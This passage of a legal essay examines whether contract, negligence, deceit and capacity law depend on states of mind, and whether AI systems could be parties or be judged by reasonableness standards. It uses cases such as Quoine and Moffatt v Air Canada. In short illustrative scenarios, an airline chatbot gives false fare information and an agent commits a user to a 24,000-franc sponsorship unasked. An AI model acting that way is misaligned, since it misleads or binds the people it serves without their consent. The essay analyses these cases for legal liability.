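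Other lawyers accept these results and keep the objective theory. Lord Mance, a British judge who sat on the Singapore court in *Quoine*, agreed with an Australian decision that had left the theory "in command of the field". He thinks the law makes an exception, for the sake of justice, and refuses to enforce a contract when one party knows the other is mistaken about its terms. In his example, a seller of new oats reads a paper on the buyer's desk while the buyer is out of the room, and learns that the buyer thinks the contract is for old oats. The words they exchanged are complete and call for new oats, but the seller cannot hold the buyer to them.

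Even if this is an exception, private knowledge has defeated an outwardly flawless agreement, and the constitutive reading in its pure form cannot account for that. But the cases don't prove that every contract needs a meeting of minds, because Lucy and Zehmer had a binding contract without one. Cohen argues in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* that American contract law uses four objective theories in different places. When courts decide whether there was an offer and an acceptance, they mostly look at words and conduct as the listener reasonably understood them. When they hear a defence such as one-sided mistake, they mostly look for evidence of what a party really intended, excluding only the parties' own testimony. If Cohen is right, contract law as a whole may not have to be either evidential or constitutive.

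### A thousand widgets

The legal scholar James Toomey uses language models to force the choice. In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) imagines what philosophers call zombies, entities that behave like people but have no mental states. In his example, as Hoffman reports it, one LLM offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that they have a deal. Neither LLM is connected to anything a human cares about. To a reasonable onlooker, this would look like agreement.

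The argument then runs as follows:

1. If outward conduct is all that counts, the two models have made a contract.
2. Courts should not enforce it.
3. Therefore outward conduct is not all that counts.

Some scholars accept that the models have a contract and see no problem. Toomey calls this view "rather profoundly out to lunch", because it would mean spending public money, and ultimately using state force, to make one chatbot deliver widgets to another. He supports the second premise in two ways.

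Toomey first draws on the philosophy of language. On one prominent view, words mean what a speaker is trying to communicate with them, and an LLM is not trying to communicate anything. Others think a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning no matter who utters it, but Toomey says even they require some intentional source before a string of words counts as communication. For example, if clouds happened to form the words of an offer, nobody could accept it.

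This is the weaker support, because a cloud spells out a sentence by accident, whereas a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and then on people's judgments of its answers, produces an offer for reasons that have a good deal to do with what offers are. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that such training can connect words to the world is controversial, but anyone who puts models in the same class as clouds needs to answer it. Skill with the language of contracts does not settle the question either way. A model might do well at predicting a term hidden from a real contract, the task set in Arbel and Hoffman (2026), without undertaking anything.

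Toomey's other argument is about why the state enforces contracts at all. People defend enforcement because it respects the parties' autonomy, protects those who rely on a promise, sustains relationships, or secures the benefits of markets. Toomey argues that each of these reasons ultimately refers to the mental states of persons. If neither party has a mind and the widgets never arrive, no one's plans have failed and no one has lost money.

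A critic could object that theories built on mental acts fit modern business badly. *Contract as Exchange*, an article in the California Law Review, makes this objection, faulting the leading philosophical accounts for not explaining why so much contracting is anonymous, vast in scale, and on terms set by the market. But the article starts from the view that contract serves autonomy, and autonomy has to belong to someone. The objection may change which mental facts a theory should include but still leave the widget exchange as pointless as before.

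Toomey concludes, as Solan does, that courts look at outward conduct because it is good evidence of what the parties actually agreed, and because relying on it stops them from lying about that later. On this view, Zehmer loses his farm because nobody should trust his claim that he was joking, and the two models have no contract because their words are not evidence of any actual agreement.

Solan's table leads to the same result more directly. If neither model means or believes anything, the exchange belongs in the third row, where courts already refuse to enforce. A supporter of the competence standard would have to deny that the exchange belongs there. If the buying model had also updated its stock forecast, reserved $1,000 and cancelled its other enquiries, it would be doing most of what a buyer who believed there was a deal would do. On the functionalist view, a state that plays this role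 counts as a belief, so the exchange would move up to the first row. Toomey's example is persuasive partly because its two models only talk.

### Binding the people behind the program

Hoffman mostly agrees with Toomey about the theory but thinks the example is too easy, because courts will see programs that businesses have put to work, not two unattached chatbots. He makes three replies on that basis.

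Legislatures have already dealt with part of the problem. Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and section 14 covers automated deals. Under the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of it or reviewed the terms. An official comment explains that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Hoffman calls this an attribution rule, which treats the program's actions as its deployer's. Toomey replies that the attribution is a fiction and needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it settles which human being is responsible.

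Both of them give too little weight to the section's wording. It refers to electronic agents *of the parties*, so the parties are someone else. UETA also applies only between parties who have each agreed to do business electronically, as the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes, and the parties who agree are people and firms. The federal E-SIGN Act, which Hoffman cites to the same effect, doesn't let a program contract for itself either. It protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

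Hoffman's next reply concerns the cases in the middle. Toomey accepts that two people may agree to be bound by whatever a program produces, as they might agree to be bound by a coin toss, and that courts should then enforce the people's agreement. Hoffman doubts that real disputes will be so clear-cut. In a paper with Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association, he describes a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause making the company cover some of the suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff take delivery and pay the invoices without knowing about the clause.

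The company authorised the program but not this term. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts the deal, including terms they never read. The company will say that it did not know, and the suppliers will reply that it deliberately avoided finding out. Hoffman observes that the doctrine was made for human sales clerks and their inattentive supervisors. It can probably be extended to cover this case, but the dispute would still be about what the company's people knew or avoided knowing, so no one would need to ask what the program understood.

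Finally, Hoffman thinks there are good reasons to enforce deals that programs make. One is that the supplier has already shipped its widgets. Another is that examining every automated purchase to see whether anyone had really agreed would be very expensive. And if "my agent did it, not me" became a defence, businesses would deploy their agents more aggressively and accept responsibility for less.

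These replies are strong against anyone who would refuse to enforce automated contracts in general. They are weaker against Toomey, who is writing about model output "entirely disconnected from subjective intent". None of them supports giving the program legal capacity. The supplier wants to be paid by the company, which has the money. The defence "my agent did it" would shift liability to a program that cannot pay, and treating the program as a party in its own right would make that defence easier to run. On this point Hoffman's argument counts against AI capacity, unless the system had enough money or insurance that the supplier would not care whether the system or the company was liable.

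### Whose care and whose knowledge

Air Canada raised a defence close to this one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, under which passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

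The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

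Hoffman says Toomey's theory allows exactly the argument the airline made. That seems unfair to Toomey, because one can deny that a chatbot makes contracts and still hold its owner to a duty of care. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, rather than enforcing a promise. Both the tribunal and the Hangzhou court assessed the care taken by the company. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, whereas the Hangzhou court thought the developer had been careful enough.

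*Quoine* is harder because the judges needed to know what somebody had been thinking. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where a company called B2C2 traded using software with hardly any human involvement. The software worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange, so it would stop if there were none. To prevent this, Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of the software, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, that it sold.

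In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. On 19 April, when ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin, the exchange's system flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay what they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether on their accounts at the best price available, which was Boonen's. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

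Quoine argued that the contracts failed for mistake, as a human trader's would if the other side had knowingly accepted an absurd offer. No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the programs could still make binding contracts for their users. The majority assessed knowledge by looking at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the contract was made. The period extends that far so that someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot plead ignorance. The question was whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and intending to exploit that. The trial judge found that he had not, and that he had been guarding against strange market conditions. The majority also held that the traders had made no mistake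 about the terms of the contracts, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Lord Mance, dissenting, thought it unrealistic to look only at what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. When B2C2's people saw the trades the next morning, they knew at once that something had gone badly wrong and said so in a message to Quoine. In his view, a court could set the contracts aside if any human trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake immediately, nobody had yet suffered by relying on the deal, and no third party had acquired an interest in it. The majority called a similar suggestion artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check.

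The judges disagreed about which moment counted, but they all looked for knowledge in a person. They could look there because the software was deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, and Boonen had chosen that output. The trial judge expected the law to develop further where a computer could be "said to have a mind of its own".

An LLM agent doesn't fit the majority's method well. It can answer the same request differently, and no programmer has chosen the price it will accept. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent writes in its working notes that a supplier has obviously misplaced the decimal point, then accepts the offer within a second. Its developers never thought about this supplier, and the hospital's staff are asleep. If only human knowledge counts, the hospital keeps the windfall, and every business has a reason to leave its agents unsupervised. A court could avoid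 that by attributing what the agent's notes record to the hospital, much as the law often attributes what employees learn at work to their company. The notes would then count as knowledge for this one purpose, in the functional sense that Chatterjee and Fromer defend for copyright, and the hospital would still be the party to the contract.

### What an AI party would need

UETA and these cases do not address whether an AI system could itself be a party to a contract. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, the commercial lawyer John Linarelli (2019) argues that a future system with general human-level abilities could. His main reason is that the objective theory works like Turing's test. A court has only the parties' words and conduct to go on, just as Turing's questioner has only the text of the answers. Linarelli holds that what AI textbooks call "weak AI", which acts as if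 it were thinking, is enough for contract, and that "strong AI", which actually thinks, is not needed.

He acknowledges the difficulty that the objective theory may be a way to prove that a contract exists, not a test of who can contract. He denies that this is an obstacle, but concedes that contract law may be unable to answer the prior question of whom the law recognises as a person.

His later account is stricter. Linarelli (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation*, sets six conditions for an AI system that takes part in making contracts with people:

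1. It can act with intention, and the intention causes what it does.
2. People are in a position to recognise and respect that intention.
3. It can share intentions with people or other AI systems.
4. It can recognise and respect the authority of law and legal obligation.
5. It can accept that a contract is a binding commitment to someone else.
6. It can do all this together with people, or in some mixed form with them.

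The third condition, shared intentionality, is the most distinctive. It is the ability to share a goal with someone else, plan for it together and carry it out. Two people carrying a piano downstairs share a goal in a way that two strangers walking to the same station do not, because each carrier adjusts to the other and will say something if their grip slips. A mill and a bakery with a ten-year flour contract are more like the piano carriers. When its lorry breaks down, the mill rings the bakery, because the bakery is planning around Monday's delivery.

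Most of this could be tested through behaviour. A system that warns its trading partners of trouble, keeps to a plan when a better offer comes along, and treats a debt differently from a forecast would show much of what Linarelli wants. The fifth condition goes further by requiring the system to "understand and accept" the contract cognitively as a binding commitment. This comes close to the understanding standard, although "cognitively" leaves room for a functional kind of understanding. The condition is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that acting as if one were thinking is enough.

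Linarelli's conditions are less demanding than they may seem, because they describe abilities that a party must have but need not use every time. People make contracts every day without using them. Someone who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms shares no plan with anybody. According to a review of Linarelli's earlier article on the law website Jotwell, contract law requires "only outward appearances" from the parties. The review also mentions the worry that click-through terms train people to behave like machines. But the person who clicks without reading could negotiate if it mattered and would know what it meant to be held to the result, and nobody can assume the same of software.

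### Agreement and capacity

The comparison with Turing's test fails in one respect, because Turing's questioner is trying to find out whether a person or a machine is answering, while a court applying the objective test assumes that there are two parties and asks what they agreed. Separate rules decide who can be a party, and appearing to qualify is not enough. In *Leslie v Sheill* (1914), a minor borrowed £400 from moneylenders by lying about his age. The English Court of Appeal refused to make him repay it, even though the lenders had every reason to think he was an adult.

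This leaves a gap in Toomey's argument. Even if only outward conduct counted between parties, two LLMs might not have made a contract, because they might not be the kind of thing that can be a party. So someone can hold the strongest version of the objective theory and still refuse to enforce the widget deal. The same gap defeats the argument that AI has legal capacity because the test is objective. Courts ignored what Zehmer was thinking, but that does not show they would have accepted something that could not think as a party. Zehmer was an adult of sound mind, and the judges checked that he had not been too drunk to know what he was doing.

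But in English law, and in countries that follow it, the two sets of rules are not completely separate. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London, a man of eighty-three had agreed to sell land when he was of unsound mind. The buyer did not know this and had no means of knowing it, and the seller's own solicitors had proposed the terms. The New Zealand Court of Appeal had undone the sale, but the Privy Council restored it. It held that if a person seems sane, the same standards apply to their contract as to anyone else's. The contract can be undone for unfairness only if the other side behaved so badly that a sane person could have undone it too.

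The rule goes back to the English case *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892). In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the UK Supreme Court restated that someone who lacked the capacity to make a contract can cancel it only if the other party knew, or ought to have known, of the incapacity. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, recorded counsel's point that the rule is consistent with the objective theory.

This is awkward for the understanding standard. If a contract required each party to understand what they were agreeing to, the old man's sale would have been void from the start, whatever the buyer knew. But the law held him to it because he had seemed to understand. A supporter of the standard can answer that the rule decides who should bear the risk of a hidden incapacity. Nearly every adult who appears to understand a land sale does understand it, so buyers can reasonably rely on the appearance, and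 the occasional seller like this one bears the loss so that everyone else's sales are secure. Solan's formation estoppel explains the rule in the same way. On this account, capacity still depends on understanding, and the law sometimes protects people who reasonably but wrongly believed that the other party understood.

*Dunhill* itself shows that Parliament and the courts can strike the balance differently. A motorcycle hit Mrs Dunhill in 1999 and caused a severe head injury. She settled her claim for £12,500. Her later advisers valued it at over £2 million, and the motorcyclist's side valued it at around £800,000. Nobody suggested that the motorcyclist knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity, so the settlement would have stood under the ordinary rule. But the rules of court require a judge to approve any settlement of a claim by someone who lacks the capacity to conduct it,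 and no judge had approved this one. The UK Supreme Court therefore set it aside, eleven years after the two sides agreed it.

Even the ordinary rule offers little to an AI system that seems competent. The seller in *Hart* was a legal person who owned the land, and the court accepted his apparent soundness of mind in place of actual soundness. Appearing to be a legal person is not a substitute for being one. A contract signed for a company that nobody has yet registered does not bind the company, however impressive its letterhead, and in England the person who signed is usually liable instead. Similarly, a chatbot that passed for a human supplier would not be bound, and a disappointed buyer would have to claim against whoever was running it.

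The position would change if a legislature made AI systems legal persons and left the English rule as it was. Most buyers would know they were dealing with a machine. If capacity required understanding, and they had reason to doubt the machine had any, they could not claim that appearances had misled them. The system, or a guardian acting for it, could then keep its good bargains and cancel the bad ones. Buyers whom the system had deceived into thinking it was human would have the safest contracts.

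## Whether negligence law ignores the mind

Contract law turned out to depend a good deal on what the parties believed. Negligence law looks like a purer example of a legal test that doesn't depend on a person's state of mind. People must pay for harm they cause by carelessness, and courts judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so someone who tried hard but fell short is still liable.

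### Menlove's haystack

The best-known case is *Vaughan v Menlove*, which an English court decided in 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near the boundary of his land. Rotting hay gives off heat and can catch fire, and over five weeks people warned Menlove several times that the stack was dangerous. He said he would chance it. Although the stack had a kind of chimney to prevent fire, it ignited, and the fire burned down two of Vaughan's cottages.

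The trial judge told the jury to consider whether Menlove had been as cautious as a prudent man would be, and they found against him. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of "not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court rejected this argument, and Chief Justice Tindal said that a rule based on each person's judgment would be as variable as the length of each person's foot.

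Menlove had heard the warnings and decided to take the risk, so a jury might have found him careless even by his own standard. Lawyers nevertheless often describe him as too unintelligent to know better, and *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) describes him as lacking normal intelligence. The court's rule covers people who cannot understand a danger, but Menlove's case did not test that part of the rule.

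Holmes defended the objective standard of negligence in *The Common Law* (1881). One of his reasons was that courts cannot measure a man's powers and limitations precisely. If that were the only reason, the standard would be a way of coping with poor evidence, and a reliable test of ability would make it unnecessary. But Holmes preferred the explanation that people who live together must each meet an average standard of conduct. Heaven may excuse a man born "hasty and awkward", he wrote, but his accidents trouble his neighbours as much as negligent ones would. This reason would still apply if courts could read minds perfectly, so it supports the constitutive reading.

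The rule can be harsh. Abbott cites a 1919 Minnesota case in which a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The court held the driver liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped, and it treated his poor sight and hearing as a reason not to drive.

A defendant's knowledge can raise the standard of care. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that people with superior skill or knowledge must take care consistent with it. A chemist who stores solvents badly cannot argue in defense that a layperson would have done the same. Courts therefore consider what is in a defendant's mind when it calls for more care, but they mostly don't accept a lack of ability as a reason for less.

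### Illness, childhood and sudden collapse

Most common-law systems hold adults with mental illness to the ordinary standard of care. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with severe paranoid schizophrenia poured petrol over himself at his nephew's home and set it alight, and the nephew was seriously burned. The English Court of Appeal held that the uncle, who had died, was liable in negligence. He would have escaped liability only if his illness had meant that he himself did nothing to cause the injury. The nephew's claim was in practice against a household insurer, which makes the result easier to accept.

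Not every court agrees. In *Fiala v Cechmanek* (2001), the Alberta Court of Appeal excused a man who attacked a driver in her car during a sudden manic episode and caused a crash. The court held that a defendant is not liable if sudden mental illness left him unable to understand his duty of care or without meaningful control over his actions.

Negligence law makes more allowance for children. Two fifteen-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers at school when a splinter damaged one girl's eye. In 1998 the English Court of Appeal asked whether an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have foreseen the injury, and decided that she would not. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and treats children under five as incapable of negligence. But a child who engages in a dangerous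 adult activity, such as driving a car, must meet the adult standard.

Sudden incapacity may also excuse a defendant. An English lorry driver crashed into a shop because a tumour had made his blood sugar fall dangerously low. He did not know about the condition, and in 1998 the Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent. In a 1970 Wisconsin case, a driver believed God had taken hold of her steering wheel, and she accelerated because she thought her car could fly. The state's supreme court accepted that a sudden delusion could excuse someone only if they had no warning of it, and the jury could find that she'd had warning.

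German law addresses capacity more openly. Under section 827 of the Civil Code, or *BGB*, people are not responsible for harm they cause while unconscious, or in a mental disturbance that rules out the free exercise of their will. The uncle in *Dunnage* might well have escaped liability on this ground. Under section 828, the liability of children from seven to seventeen depends on the test of insight. The section also exempts children under ten from liability for accidents with cars and trains, unless they cause the harm intentionally. The legislature added this exemption because it accepted that young children judge speed and distance poorly in traffic.

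When a twelve-year-old breaks a window with a stone, German courts therefore first ask whether this particular child could recognise that throwing it was wrong and that he might have to answer for it. If he could, they ask whether a normal twelve-year-old would have taken more care. Only the second question uses an objective standard, and courts reach it only after testing the child's own understanding.

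### What the exceptions presuppose

These exceptions may be evidence that the objective standard was always meant for agents who can meet it. Holmes wrote that the law requires ordinary capacity to avoid harming one's neighbours "unless a clear and manifest incapacity be shown". He allowed for blindness and infancy, and thought pronounced insanity should be an excuse if it clearly made someone unable to comply. It also makes little sense to say that a two-year-old should have been more careful, because a two-year-old cannot act on that advice.

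But if capacity were a precondition of liability, *Dunnage* would be wrong, and so would the rule in most of the common-law world. It would also be hard to explain why American courts hold a thirteen-year-old driver to an adult's standard. He lacks an adult's judgment, but the courts apply that standard because other road users need protection. Section 829 of the German code complicates matters further. If someone escapes liability because of age or mental disturbance, and no supervisor can pay, a court may still order compensation as far as fairness requires in view of both sides' circumstances. A rich child may therefore have to pay a poor victim without having been at fault.

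These rules look more like judgments about fairness. Children are easy to identify, everyone was once a child, and it seems wrong to burden someone for life over a mistake made at six. Mental illness is harder to verify, and judges have long worried that defendants would fake it. On this view, the exceptions spare people from a standard that would be unfair to them, but don't set requirements that every defendant must meet.

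In 1988, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré suggested a way to combine the two explanations. He argued that it is fair to hold people to a standard they will sometimes miss, as long as they have the general ability to meet it most of the time. Since they get credit for good outcomes, they can also be held responsible for bad ones. This fits the law better than requiring that a person be able to meet the standard on each occasion. Negligence law assumes that adults in general can notice danger and act on it, and courts rarely check whether a particular adult can. Seriously ill defendants are a harder case because they may lack even the general ability, and in these cases courts have mostly put the victim's need for compensation first.

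The assumption about adults would not extend to an AI system. Someone would have to establish that systems of its kind can notice danger and respond to it, and a long safety record in varied conditions would be good evidence. This favours the competence standard, but the German test of insight would be harder to pass on a record alone, because a system might avoid breaking windows without understanding that it could owe compensation for breaking one. As with the rules that protect children from bad bargains, fairness to the system would matter only if it had interests of its own.

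### Judging a machine's conduct

Several writers would nevertheless apply a reasonableness standard to what AI systems do. Judging a machine's conduct this way does not give the machine a legal duty to anyone, and under these proposals people or companies pay the damages.

Abbott points out that under American law, a crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by is liable only for carelessness. If a computer-operated crane makes the same mistake, its manufacturer is strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, as for any defective product. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. He would judge the computer's mistake by the negligence standard too, as long as the manufacturer proves that the computer is safer on average than a person. Courts would look at what the computer did, not at how the company had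 designed it. He writes that what the computer was "thinking" makes no difference to the victim.

This applies Holmes's argument to machines, but Abbott does not conclude that machines should have legal capacity. He would make the manufacturer and the rest of the supply chain pay, because computers have no property and the threat of liability would not influence them as it might a person. *Reasonable Robots*, his 2020 restatement of the proposal, also makes the suppliers liable.

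Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would hold human defendants to the standard of a "reasonable computer". Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at forty miles an hour, and the driver cannot stop in time. If a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no careful human could have done better. Nearly every driver would then be held to a standard they could not meet, which is what Menlove's lawyers complained had happened to him.

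Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a statistical test. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause two injuries per million miles and existing AI drivers cause one. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 1.9, and a new system that causes 1.5 injuries per million miles is reasonable. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate falls to 1.1, and the same system, unchanged, becomes negligent.

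The company that released the system would be liable for injuries the system caused if the system did worse than the combined rate. In an interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted that the company would owe nothing for a death caused by a malfunction in its car if the system had beaten that rate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that this approach spares courts from inquiring into how an AI system works. But it differs from the negligence standard for people. A driver who runs a red light after thirty years without an accident is still negligent, because the court judges what she did at the light. Diamantis would judge the system's record instead, which makes his proposal a very pure competence test, though one for deciding when companies must pay.

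More recent proposals put the standard on the developer directly. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the "Reasonable Agent" to define the developer's duty of care, although the name suggests a standard for the AI system. The developer should build the agent to check its constraints, be open about what it knows, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. An agent built to this standard would have asked him first. Yao also notes that a recent California law, AB 316, stops developers and users from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

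*Operational Agency* similarly treats a system's safeguards, human oversight and training constraints as evidence of whether its developer took reasonable care. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests holding those who design, deploy or supervise agents liable, much as an employer can be liable for choosing or supervising staff carelessly. It considers a higher standard for agents built for a specialised field, but warns that this could discourage large developers from building them. Lawfare notes that a user may also be at fault for carelessly using a system that someone else trained.

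*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, rejects the idea that a good enough machine can take care. It describes care as a relationship between people that involves perceiving others, putting what one sees in context and acting on it as a human would. On this view, someone who hands a task to a machine that cannot do this has let other people down, even if the decision to use the machine was reasonable. That person should compensate anyone the machine harms, without proof of fault. This is closer to the understanding standard than the other proposals are. A pedestrian might still prefer a car that never hits her to an attentive driver who sometimes does. But the argument gives a reason why her compensation should not depend on the machine's average performance.

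### Where the law asks what someone thought

Negligence is only one way of committing a legal wrong, and others depend on what the defendant actually believed or intended. In 1477 Chief Justice Brian said that a man's thought cannot be tried, because the devil himself does not know it, but his remark is weak authority for the idea that thoughts never matter in law. It concerned what one party to a sale must communicate to the other. The buyer claimed that he could take some crops if they pleased him, and Brian thought he should have told the seller that they did.

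Four centuries later, Lord Justice Bowen took the opposite view in the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had invited the public to lend it money, saying that it would spend the loan on its buildings and on developing its business, when they actually wanted the money to pay pressing debts. A lender sued them for deceit, and they argued that a statement about intentions was not a statement of fact. Bowen answered that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". He acknowledged that it was very difficult to prove, but said that if a court could find out what it was, misdescribing it was a false statement of fact.

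The same invitation shows how much the directors' minds mattered. Bowen thought it also gave a false impression of the company's mortgages in two respects, but those complaints failed because the lender had not proved that the directors did this dishonestly. The complaint about the purpose of the loan succeeded. An objective test would have had trouble separating the three complaints, since all three statements were misleading and appeared in the same document.

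The House of Lords confirmed the point in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent, which the directors honestly expected but did not get. They were not liable for deceit, because an honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable. Menlove's plea, which failed in negligence, would have succeeded against a claim of deceit. An English judge had made the same distinction in 1813 in a case of slander of title, which means wrongly casting doubt on someone's ownership. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes him asking whether the defendant "did or did not entertain the opinion he communicated", rather than what a sensible man would have thought.

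Holmes resisted this in *Fraud, Malice, and Intent*, a later lecture in *The Common Law*, where he argued that these civil wrongs do not require actual wickedness. He was right about wickedness, and Bowen agreed that it does not matter why someone tells a lie. But a liar must still know that the statement is false or not care whether it is true, and both are facts about the liar's mind.

Criminal law takes more account of the defendant's mind. Under the rules English judges laid down after Daniel M'Naghten's trial in 1843, defendants can plead insanity if a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing, or from knowing that it was wrong. A delusion that leaves someone liable in negligence may therefore excuse them from punishment, which makes sense if compensation and blame serve different purposes. In 1960 the House of Lords tried to make intent in murder objective as well.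 A driver had thrown a policeman off his moving car and killed him, and the judges held that the driver must be taken to have intended whatever a reasonable man would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967 by telling juries to decide what the defendant really intended or foresaw, drawing whatever inferences seemed proper from all the evidence.

Intention in civil law has a similar history. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a practical joker told a woman that her husband had been badly hurt in an accident, and the shock made her ill. The judge imputed to him an intention to cause such harm because his act was so plainly likely to cause it. The UK Supreme Court rejected imputed intention in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015). A court may infer an intention from what people did, but it may not attribute to them an intention they did not have.

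The judges in *Edgington* inferred the directors' state of mind from outside evidence, so they did not need the direct access to thought that Brian said even the devil lacked. Lord Justice Fry went through the company's debts. It owed £5,000 to its bankers and another £5,000 on a mortgage, and it had to pay £3,500 in instalments by April 1884 or face a demand for the whole of a larger loan. The directors had all attended the board meeting that considered its finances, and they made damaging admissions under cross-examination. A doctor in 1885 would have judged the state of a man's digestion in much the same way, from what he ate, how he looked and what he said about it.

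Judges can reason like this because they know how people with creditors tend to behave. They have no comparable experience of AI systems, so they would need more help from experts to interpret the same kind of evidence. Deciding whose mind to examine is harder. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent gave the buyer of a bungalow an assurance that he believed, but the owner knew facts that cast doubt on it. The owner did not know that the agent had given the assurance. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. If a purchasing program sends a supplier a false assurance that the money is in the bank, and the only people who know the money is missing do not know what the program sends to suppliers, then perhaps nobody has committed deceit. The supplier would instead have to prove that the company running the program was careless.

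## How capacity tests for people measure understanding

The directors in *Edgington* were competent adults, so the court only had to find out what they had been thinking. When dementia, mental illness or a brain injury puts someone's competence in doubt, courts and doctors ask whether the person understands, and the legal rules use the word "understand". These rules are the best legal support for the understanding standard. But an assessor can only infer understanding from what a person says and does, and an AI system might easily produce the same evidence.

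### The legal tests

The English test for making a will comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). John Banks believed that evil spirits and a long-dead man were pursuing him, but the court upheld his will because the delusions had not affected it. Chief Justice Cockburn held that people making a will must understand what a will is and does, and the extent of their property. They must also be able to "comprehend and appreciate" the claims of those who might expect something, and no disorder of the mind may distort their choice. The Gazette, Britain's official public record, adds that a complicated will or estate calls for more understanding than a simple one. *Test for Capacity to Execute Will* quotes a passage in which Cockburn, who had no reason in 1870 to consider non-human minds, also insisted on "the intellectual and moral faculties common to our nature".

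For contracts, many American courts follow section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). It lets people cancel a contract if mental illness or defect left them unable to understand "in a reasonable manner" the nature and consequences of the transaction. They can also cancel if they understood it but could not act reasonably, provided the other side had reason to know of their condition. Unlike the seller in *Hart v O'Connor*, someone who did not understand can therefore cancel even if the other side did not know of their condition. But if the terms were fair and the other side was unaware of the illness, the right to cancel ends once performance or changed circumstances would make cancelling unjust.

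In *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals explained how this test fits with the objective theory. In the 1870s the US Supreme Court had said that a "lunatic" has nothing that the law recognises as a mind, and local courts had taken this to mean that such a person's contracts were void. The 2013 case concerned a lease that a woman in her eighties had signed while mentally incapacitated. The court abandoned the old rule, partly because contracts now depend on outward assent rather than a meeting of minds. But it also adopted section 15, so the woman's signature was enough to make a lease, and her lack of understanding gave her, or someone acting for her, the power to cancel it. Nobody had used that power, and the trial judge had refused to let a later buyer of the property rely on her incapacity to evict the tenants.

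A person can be coherent and still fail a capacity test. In 1986 Viola Farnum, who was ninety, sold her Cape Cod house, worth $115,000, for $64,900 to a twenty-four-year-old man who mowed her lawn. At the closing she was cheerful, chatted with the lawyers and made everyone coffee. The trial judge thought this lucid interval was enough, but the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed in *Farnum v. Silvano* (1989). The court reasoned that she might have known the price was low without grasping how unreasonable it was to accept it when she would soon need money for nursing care. It said she lacked "contextual understanding".

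The judges could infer Farnum's state of mind only from her behaviour. She had hidden her cat from the police, asked where the people upstairs had gone although the house had no upstairs, and broken into her own home when a neighbour had the key. They weighed three years of such behaviour against one good afternoon. They also called the buyer's awareness of her condition the decisive factor, so the case does not rest on her understanding alone.

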